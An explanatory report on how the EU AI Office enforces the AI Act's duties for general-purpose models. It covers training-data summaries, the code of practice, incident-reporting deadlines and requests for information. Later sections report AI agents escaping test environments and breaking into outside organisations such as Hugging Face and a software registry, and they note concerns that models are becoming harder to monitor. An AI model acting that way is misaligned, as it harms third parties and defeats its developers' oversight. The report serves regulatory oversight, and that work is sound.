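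In January 2026 researchers found only five documents to assess. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public datasets, Microsoft had answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as a public summary, so the scores may be low partly because the researchers compared it with a form the company was not trying to complete. The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

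These grades do not measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that disclose more than they must. A summary could therefore lose marks while meeting every legal requirement. The second person saw the first person's scores, which makes the absence of any disagreement less reassuring. High grades can also require little disclosure. Bria, an image-generation company that trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little information about such data.

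The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) has since applied the same method to many more summaries. By 7 August 2026, days after enforcement began, it had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. Its running index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Of the 64 summaries graded there, 27 have a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best grades mostly belong to small European projects, which shows that the template is not too difficult for a company with few lawyers.

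The increase from five summaries to 39 suggests that the prospect of fines prompted more summaries than the legal duty alone, which had already applied for a year. The later increase to 80 is less impressive because it includes summaries that were not due until 2027, for old models such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, and because the number of missing summaries also grew. Models without a summary made up about a third of the total both times (20 of 59, then 46 of 126), though this share is approximate because one summary can cover several models.

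AIAL's list of missing summaries may wrongly include some models and omit others. It includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025 as an update to a model from that May, so Anthropic may have until 2027 to publish the summary. Alibaba and Moonshot appear nowhere in the index, although AIAL had complained in August that it could find a summary from only one Chinese provider. The researchers could also have overlooked summaries, which they describe as very difficult to find. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a smaller survey by Maynard from July 2026, covers 11 models whose summaries ranged in format from PDFs to an interactive web page. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend an official register, which would solve most of this problem.

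Such a list is still useful to enforcers as a source of leads. The Commission has since approached developers that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Are these documents only paperwork?

A sceptic could still doubt that these duties make anyone safer. A technical file describes a model without changing it, so even a dangerous model can have a perfect file. Providers write the documents themselves, and no independent auditor checks the summaries. Maynard also shows that the size ranges reveal little, since SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same range for text as Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these broad ranges over precise figures.

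The summary's benefit is uncertain even for copyright holders, its main audience. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that they still have to prove in court that a provider used their work, and questions how far the summary can help them.

Other people's safety work depends on these documents. According to Recital 101 of the AI Act, legislators required them because downstream providers need to understand a model to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, can test its product for bias much better if it knows what data the model was trained on.

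Investigators also need this documentation. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the AI Office will want to know what the provider tested before release and what it found. A file written at the time of release is better evidence than an account the provider's lawyers put together afterwards. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm such files prevent, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning rather than data.

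The sceptic is largely right about the public summary, whose main purpose is to help people exercise their rights, but the summary can sometimes expose a safety problem. AIAL noticed that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data. The omission does not prove that xAI failed to remove it, but the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask xAI whether it did.

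The objection is much weaker against the technical file and the downstream information, which investigators and other companies need for safety work. Researchers and journalists cannot check these documents, so if the AI Office mainly follows up public complaints, it will spend most of its effort on the training-data summary, which matters least for safety.

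## The code of practice and what signing it changes

The Act seldom specifies how much detail a document needs or how soon a report must arrive. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other interested groups, and signing it is voluntary. The code matters most for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 sets no fixed deadlines for their providers' additional duties, while the code sets deadlines as short as two days.

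### The three chapters

The transparency chapter covers the technical file and the information for downstream providers, both of which signatories can record in a standard form. Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues note in *EU’s General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* that most fields have a recommended limit of 200 or 300 words, so the Commission evidently expects summaries.

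The copyright chapter turns the general duty to have a copyright policy into specific commitments. A signatory's crawlers must obey robots.txt, must not get around paywalls and must stay away from websites known for persistent piracy. The signatory must also take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright and name a contact for complaints. The public summary of training content is a separate duty with its own mandatory template.

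The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments put the four duties in Article 55 into practice. Before release, a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, tests the model for each of them and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with acceptance criteria it wrote itself, leaving a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

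A signatory decides which attackers its security must withstand, including its own staff, and chooses protections to match. A model is exempt from this commitment if a more capable one can be freely downloaded, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the code requires less here than the Act appears to.

### What a signature proves

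Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate for this purpose. They confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is adequate.

Signing the code proves little about whether a provider complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a provider followed every measure and still broke the Act. A harmonised standard, a technical norm that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give stronger protection because a provider that meets it is legally presumed to comply. The code is a temporary substitute until suitable standards exist.

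The code also covers only part of Chapter V. A signatory that fails to notify the Commission under Article 52, or to appoint a representative under Article 54, cannot use the code as a defence. A provider that signs only some chapters of the code gets the benefit of signing only for those chapters.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and each signatory can then decide whether to sign the new version. A company that withdrew would still have all its duties under the Act, but would have to prove compliance in some other way.

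### The framework and the model report

Signatories with systemic-risk models must give the AI Office two main documents. The safety and security framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, including its criteria for accepting risk and who is responsible for what. The model report applies the framework to one model, giving the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable.

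Suppose the company in the earlier example had notified the Commission on time, on 18 January 2027, and plans to release its first systemic-risk model on 1 June. Leaving public holidays aside, its deadlines would be:

| Step | Deadline in the code | Last date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 15 February 2027 |
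| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approving it | 22 February |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By the time of release | 1 June |
| Give it the report late, with an interim report first | Up to 15 business days after release | 22 June |
| Update the report, if the model is among the company's most capable | At least every six months | 1 December |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 1 June 2028 |

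The first deadline under the code depends on the date of notification, so a company that breaks Article 52 by notifying late gets more time to meet it. In the original example, the company notified 51 days late, on 10 March. Its framework would then be due on 7 April, also 51 days later than if it had notified on time.

The company can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and only if it promptly supplies an interim report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the test results. For up to three weeks, the public could therefore be using a model for which the AI Office has the company's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. This is a generous concession for a powerful model, but the good-faith condition gives signatories a reason to meet their other deadlines, because the Office may refuse the extra time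 to a company with a record of lateness.

The company must also update the model report when something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, then five business days after approving the update to send it to the AI Office. Because the company controls when it approves the update, it can postpone the five-day deadline by approving slowly. The AI Office would then have to argue that the delay was unreasonable.

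A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, or if a new model will replace it as the company's most capable within a month.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The code grades the deadline by the kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
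|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The code treats a cyberattack as more urgent than a death, probably because an attack can spread while the company investigates, so a quick warning can prevent more of the harm.

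The time runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the incident. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the signatory's response. The root cause analysis can come later, but the signatory must state which information it does not yet have. It then sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code allows later initial reports only "in exceptional circumstances".

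If the example company learned on 10 September 2027 that its model had been involved in a serious cyberattack, its initial report would be due by 15 September. If it filed that report on 15 September, an intermediate report would be due by 13 October. If it resolved the incident on 1 November, the final report would be due by 31 December.

The Commission has published a template for serious incident reports. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has also made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to advise against filing, though a report may still alert the AI Office to a breach.

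### What counts as a serious incident

Two incidents involving OpenAI, a signatory, show how much depends on the definition. In July 2026, its models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The code's deadline applies to the report to the AI Office and depends on when OpenAI first suspected its own models, so the five days between these dates do not show that OpenAI met it. OpenAI did inform the Office of the incident.

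OpenAI filed no formal report about the other incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit vulnerabilities. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report rather narrowly.

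OpenAI's position is at least arguable. The five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement has led to a serious breach, and a failed attempt to break in may not qualify. Under the code, a near miss is instead a possible reason to update the model report. A signatory could therefore decide that an event like this needed no incident report but still have to explain in the model report why the risks remained acceptable.

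The Act's exemption for research and development covers testing a model before release, but not testing it in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawyers and legislators are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

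Signatories may have promised more than the Act requires here, because the code commits them to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. If the exemption does apply to an escaped model, a signatory that did not report the escape would breach the code but not the Act.

### When a signatory misses a deadline

Breaking the code is not itself a breach of the Act, so to fine a company that missed a deadline in the code, the Commission must show that the company also infringed a provision of the Act. How easily it can show this depends on which deadline the company missed.

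A late incident report is the easiest case. If the example company reported the cyberattack on 25 September instead of 15 September, the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue" under Article 55(1)(c). The company could hardly call the five-day limit unreasonable after agreeing to it. It would have to explain why it did not send the basic facts sooner, and it would have a better excuse if the attack had disabled its systems than if the report was waiting for a manager's signature.

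A late model report is harder to punish because Article 55 does not mention one. Suppose the company releases its model on 1 June and sends the report on 15 July, more than three weeks after the extended deadline. If dated records show that it completed the risk assessment in May, it was probably only late in telling the AI Office. But if the tests were still unfinished on 1 June, it broke Article 55.

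A late framework is the lapse with the weakest link to the Act, which does not require a document of that name. The Commission would have to argue that the company could not have assessed the risks of a model already in training because it had no settled criteria for acceptable risk.

In all these cases, the company can no longer rely on the code to prove that it complied on that point. The AI Office may ask for other evidence and may look more closely at the rest of the company's work.

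Because the code was new in July 2025, the Commission announced that it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all of it as acting in good faith and would help them adhere to it. A company that signed then can hardly still claim this leniency in December 2026, but a new signatory might reasonably ask for the same treatment.

### Who has signed

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

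The number of signatories has fallen. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight of those were no longer listed and one new signatory, AI Studio Delta, had been added, leaving 21. The eight include Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, and none is a major model developer. Some may have concluded that they were not providers. The change hardly affects enforcement against the most advanced models, but it shows that the number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's reach.

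xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta refused to sign anything. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, a complaint that Meta's refusal makes less convincing. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all absent, although some of their models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

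Signatories also work together in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which first met at the end of January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Its official purpose is to help signatories apply the code coherently, and its members coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. This could make enforcement easier, since a company that helped define "serious cybersecurity breach" cannot later claim to have misunderstood the term. The taskforce also gives the largest developers regular influence over how their regulator interprets the rules, while Meta and the Chinese companies have no seat.

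### What non-signatories must do

Articles 53 and 55 impose the same duties on Meta as on Google, but Meta, as a non-signatory, has to show in its own way that it fulfils them. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures are sufficient, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about how they work.

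The code affects even companies that don't sign it. Suppose a non-signatory takes 12 days to report a serious cyberattack. The code's five-day limit does not apply to it, so it can argue that 12 days was prompt in the circumstances. But the AI Office will know that more than a dozen competitors have accepted the five-day limit, and will probably ask why this company's investigation took so much longer.

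It is unclear how much difference signing makes in practice. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, show that it expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. There seem to be no published figures on whether non-signatories have received more requests than signatories since then.

Signing the code does not stop the AI Office from questioning a provider. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the office has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. It questioned them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

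Commitments under the code can also reduce a fine. Under Article 101(1), the Commission must take account of commitments "made" in a code of practice, alongside factors such as the gravity of the infringement. The guidelines are stricter and mention only commitments the provider has "implemented" as a possible mitigating factor. On that reading, a company that promised to report within five days and took 15 gets no credit for that promise, though it may get some for the commitments it kept. The guidelines do not treat a broken commitment as a reason to increase the fine. If they did, companies would have a reason not to sign.

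### Does the code reward promises?

Critics can fairly object that a company gains the Commission's trust as soon as it signs, before anyone has checked what it does. The company also writes much of the standard the AI Office will judge it by, because it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and the safety chapter repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" that leave room for interpretation. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI published a useful but self-reported account of how its practices align with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

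Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is partly wrong about signatories, who commit to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show it to the AI Office on request. But this record is not public, and non-signatories have made no such commitment, so her proposal would still add something.

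Defenders of the code reply that a regulator needs something definite to check. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The defenders' argument is persuasive for the procedural steps, where the code gives the AI Office deadlines to check instead of the Act's phrase "undue delay".

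The reply is less persuasive for the quality of the safety work. The Office can check whether a company has defined levels of risk and followed its own rules, but it will struggle to prove that the levels are too lax. The code does help by requiring each model report to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Its staff can then see whether a reassuring score came from a hard test or an easy one.

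The Commission can also make vague commitments more precise without rewriting the code. In October 2026, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. The study includes a detailed checklist. An official can use such a list to see whether a company has put a named executive in charge of monitoring risk, and whether that person also runs product development, which the code discourages. Similar checklists for risk criteria would be more valuable but much harder to write.

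The most useful commitment for enforcement may be a little-known requirement that signatories record, in each yearly assessment of their framework, every instance in which they failed to follow it, and why. The code does not clearly require them to send this record to the AI Office, so the Office would have to ask for it. Google, for example, released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so its record should have been ready by November 2026, unless Google had already carried out an assessment or the model legally counts as an older one.

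## How the AI Office finds missed steps and demands information

Before officials at the AI Office can ask a useful question, they need some reason to suspect that a provider has missed a step. Article 89(1), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including their adherence to the code of practice. How much it can notice without help varies from duty to duty:

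| Missed step | Who is likely to notice | How the AI Office would hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Experts who follow the field, the provider's staff | Scientific panel alert, whistleblower report |
| Technical file | The provider's staff, its EU representative | Whistleblower report, the representative's notice that it has ended its mandate |
| Information for downstream providers | Customers | Complaint under Article 89(2) |
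| Public training summary | Anyone | Its own search, outside researchers |
| Framework or model report under the code | The AI Office | Its own records of what is due |
| Serious incident report | Victims, security researchers, the provider's staff | Press coverage, whistleblower report |

The Office's own records help most with companies that already cooperate. Once a signatory has notified the Office of a model, officials can calculate when its framework is due and check whether it has arrived. They have no such date for a company that never notified the Office. AIAL has already done much of the searching for training summaries and is sharing its findings with the Office.

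### Complaints from customers

Downstream providers have a right to complain to the Commission about the provider of the model they build on. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to email a signed form that explains why they count as downstream providers and gives enough facts for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The channel covers Articles 53 to 55, so a downstream provider can complain about a missing training summary as well as about information it is owed itself. Article 89(2) more broadly allows complaints about any infringement of the Act, which would include a failure to notify under Article 52, but the Commission's page does not mention that case.

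The complainant cannot stay anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused provider can read the file to defend itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs proceedings against model providers, the provider gets access only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, and the Commission can redact business secrets. The provider may therefore wait a long time to see the complaint, but a precise question from the AI Office about one customer's integration could reveal who complained much sooner.

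Complainants have little control over what happens after they file. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before it drops the case. A company whose complaint doesn't lead to proceedings has no such right, and the rules set no deadline for deciding whether to act on a complaint.

Authors, newspapers and members of the public cannot use this channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it covers only AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A photographer who finds that a provider has published no training summary can write to the AI Office but cannot file a formal complaint, even though the summary exists mainly for rights holders.

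### Whistleblowers and the scientific panel

People professionally connected to a provider can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. According to PPC Land, the Office can use the tool's secure inbox to ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. The tool is probably the best way to get staff testimony that would expose a false or backdated technical file.

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" under *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground is useful when a provider has not notified the Commission of a new model. If the model performs as well as the leading ones, the panel can send an alert without knowing the training compute. The panel has no grounds for an alert over ordinary paperwork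 failures, such as a missing copyright policy or a late training summary.

An alert needs the votes of a majority of the members, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If the Office first asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.

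The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. A third of the members must agree, and they must show that the panel cannot do its work without the answers. The Office may still refuse. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated in November, mentions no alert.

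### Technical compliance dialogues

When the Office suspects that a provider has missed a step, it usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission announced that these informal talks, which began in August 2025, would continue after 2 August 2026 and might intensify.

The Act does not mention such talks, but it does provide for a structured dialogue, a formal exchange that the Office may open before it sends a request for information. An invitation to a structured dialogue or a request for information restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. Informal talks are not on the list of steps with this effect, though the list is not exhaustive.

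Dialogue works well with a provider that wants to comply. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. But each company decided how much to cooperate. In May 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had offered access to its technology on its own initiative, while talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that point, KFGO reported.

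In late July, however, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately about their recent hacking incidents before the news became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had no power at the time to demand this information, and they left open whether they would follow up more formally.

### The Office's staff

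Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that would use the new powers. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

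Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office is significantly under-resourced for its task. He contrasts it with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and could draw on years of experience with competition law. He also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The Digital Omnibus has meanwhile given the Office additional work on AI systems.

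The staff shortage will matter most when the Office has to check the answers. A few officials can send the same questionnaire to 30 companies at once, but checking a compute estimate against chip logs or a safety claim against raw test results takes specialists and time. With so few people, the Office is likely to catch a company that sends nothing but may well miss one that sends a plausible but false document, even though false information does more damage.

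Informal dialogue requires the AI Office to meet and follow up with each company, whereas a formal request leaves most of the initial work to the provider. Limited staffing is therefore also a weaker argument for informal dialogue than it first appears.

### What a request for information must state

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This could include a representative's mandate or the calculation behind a compute estimate. The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings first. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer or the EU representative may reply, but the provider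 remains responsible for what they send.

In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same limit presumably applies under the AI Act, so the Commission could ask a provider when it first estimated its training compute, but not why it had unlawfully failed to notify.

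Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets no minimum or maximum time for answering a request. The Commission chooses a deadline that takes account of the circumstances, and the period starts on the first working day after the company receives the request. If the company from the earlier examples receives a request for its technical file on Friday 5 November 2027, with 30 days to reply, the period starts on Monday 8 November and ends on Tuesday 7 December.

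The company can ask for an extension, but it must do so before 7 December and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are well supported and whether the delay would harm its investigation. A provider has a reasonable case if it has to search through years of chip logs, but a poor one if it wants two more months to supply a technical file. The file should already exist, and asking for so much time suggests that it does not.

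The provider must send its reply electronically with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The reply counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, not the day the provider sends the file. If the provider uploads its documents on the evening of 7 December and the Commission acknowledges them the next morning, the official date of receipt is 8 December. The regulation does not specify whether this makes the reply late, so a careful provider would send it a few days early.

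A file counts as not received at all in any of these cases:

- The file, or part of it, does not open or is unusable.
- It contains a virus or other malware.
- The Commission cannot verify the signature.

In these cases, the Commission must tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. An honest technical mistake should therefore do no harm. If the provider does not correct it, however, the law treats its reply as never having been submitted.

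### Can the Commission fine silence?

Mätzler reports that the first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". The title is unfortunate because the term has a technical meaning in EU competition law and under the DSA. Under those rules, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. To fine a company for not answering, the Commission must first demand the information in a formal decision.

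The text of the AI Act gives little support to the idea that a provider could leave the August questions unanswered. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions, and it states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request", and lists false answers as an alternative ground. If ignoring a request carried no fine, a company could be fined for answering only nine questions out of ten but not for answering none.

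The provider has one decent counterargument. Article 91(4) requires the request to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for failing to reply. A company that received a letter with "simple" in its title and no warning about failing to reply could argue that it reasonably thought an answer was optional, as it would be under the DSA, and that it was therefore not negligent. This argument might reduce a fine, or even prevent the first one, but no court has ruled on it yet.

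The argument would be unlikely to work twice, because the Commission can send a reminder that states the consequences of not replying. A company that stayed silent after that would be doing so knowingly. Officials could avoid the dispute by putting that warning in every request and dropping the word "simple".

### The requests of August to November 2026

The AI Office used this power within weeks of receiving it. The main events were:

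| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed the Commission about hacking incidents |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 26 August | The press reports that more than 30 companies have received one |
| 1 September | The Commission publicly confirms the requests |
| 9 and 14 October | Virkkunen describes the requests in two speeches |
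| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 24 November | A newsletter relays news of additional questions to both companies |

Accounts of the starting date differ because news of the requests came out in stages. Mätzler, who is well placed to know because his firm works for providers, gives 24 August. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, covers the confirmation of 1 September. Read alone, it could easily give the impression that the requests had just gone out.

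The Commission asked separate sets of questions about safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a Euractiv interview with Virkkunen, describes one set for selected developers of the most advanced models and another on copyright for more than 30 companies. Mätzler instead describes a general request with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. These accounts are compatible if the leading developers received both sets. It is less clear whether "more than 30" includes every recipient or only the companies that received the copyright questions.

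In the safety questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and data centres, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Most of these questions concern the safety work itself, but a signatory should already have covered much of this in its framework and model reports, so officials can also compare the answers with those documents.

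The copyright questions dealt with procedural breaches more directly. The Commission sent them to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions, so it had tried dialogue with at least some of them first. The choice of companies also fits the pattern in the table at the start of this section, since a missing summary is the breach that outsiders can most easily see.

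The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied by the time it published. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A company that received no questions may therefore have already satisfied the Office, or may only have been in talks with it.

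On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating two companies over break-ins by their models that summer. One company's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. "Investigating" here means that the Commission was asking questions, which it can do without opening proceedings. Virkkunen spoke about these requests in Dublin the same day but did not name the companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the requests were new or part of the August round.

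By late November, the Commission had gone on to ask both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The number of incidents reveals the most about whether the companies met their procedural duties. If a company reports seven incidents and the Office has files on three, officials can ask why they never heard about the other four. The scientific panel has already raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

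### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that these questions fall outside the Act because the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents that escape from a test, and that treating an escape as putting the agent into service is a stretch.

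The Act's text gives him considerable support. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Act's scope also covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, but for models it refers only to placing them on the EU market. Nobody has offered a model that escaped from a laboratory to customers.

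A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but considers it enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission believes this happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

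If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, as this position holds, the developer has no duty under it to prevent the escape. The developer also cannot know in advance whether the Act will apply to a given test, because that depends on whether the test goes wrong and harms someone in the EU. The comparison with a virus does not resolve these problems, because biosafety rules bind a laboratory before anything gets out.

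The Commission may have a better argument in its rule that all versions from the same large pre-training run count as one model. If OpenAI was testing a new version of a model it already sold in the EU, the model was arguably already on the market, and the exemption for research before that point no longer applied. One of the two models that escaped was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. By 7 August, AIAL was treating Sol as a released model that should have had a training summary. The argument therefore depends largely on when OpenAI first offered Sol in the EU and which pre-training run each of the escaped models came from.

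Scannell's reading seems stronger for a model that shares no pre-training run with any product in the EU. The Commission would have to rely on the effects of the escape, and a court might well tell it to ask legislators for a clearer rule.

The Commission can request information in more situations than it can impose penalties. Article 91 lets it seek what it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and both companies are providers because they sell other models in the EU. The Commission needs facts about the tests to work out whether the Act applied to them. It would be strange if a company could withhold those facts by claiming that the Act didn't apply, since the Commission needs them to check that claim. Neither company appears to have refused to answer.

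If Scannell is right about the duties themselves, the Office would depend on the code and on private briefings like those in July to learn about the most capable models, which developers test before anyone else can use them.

### How soon to escalate

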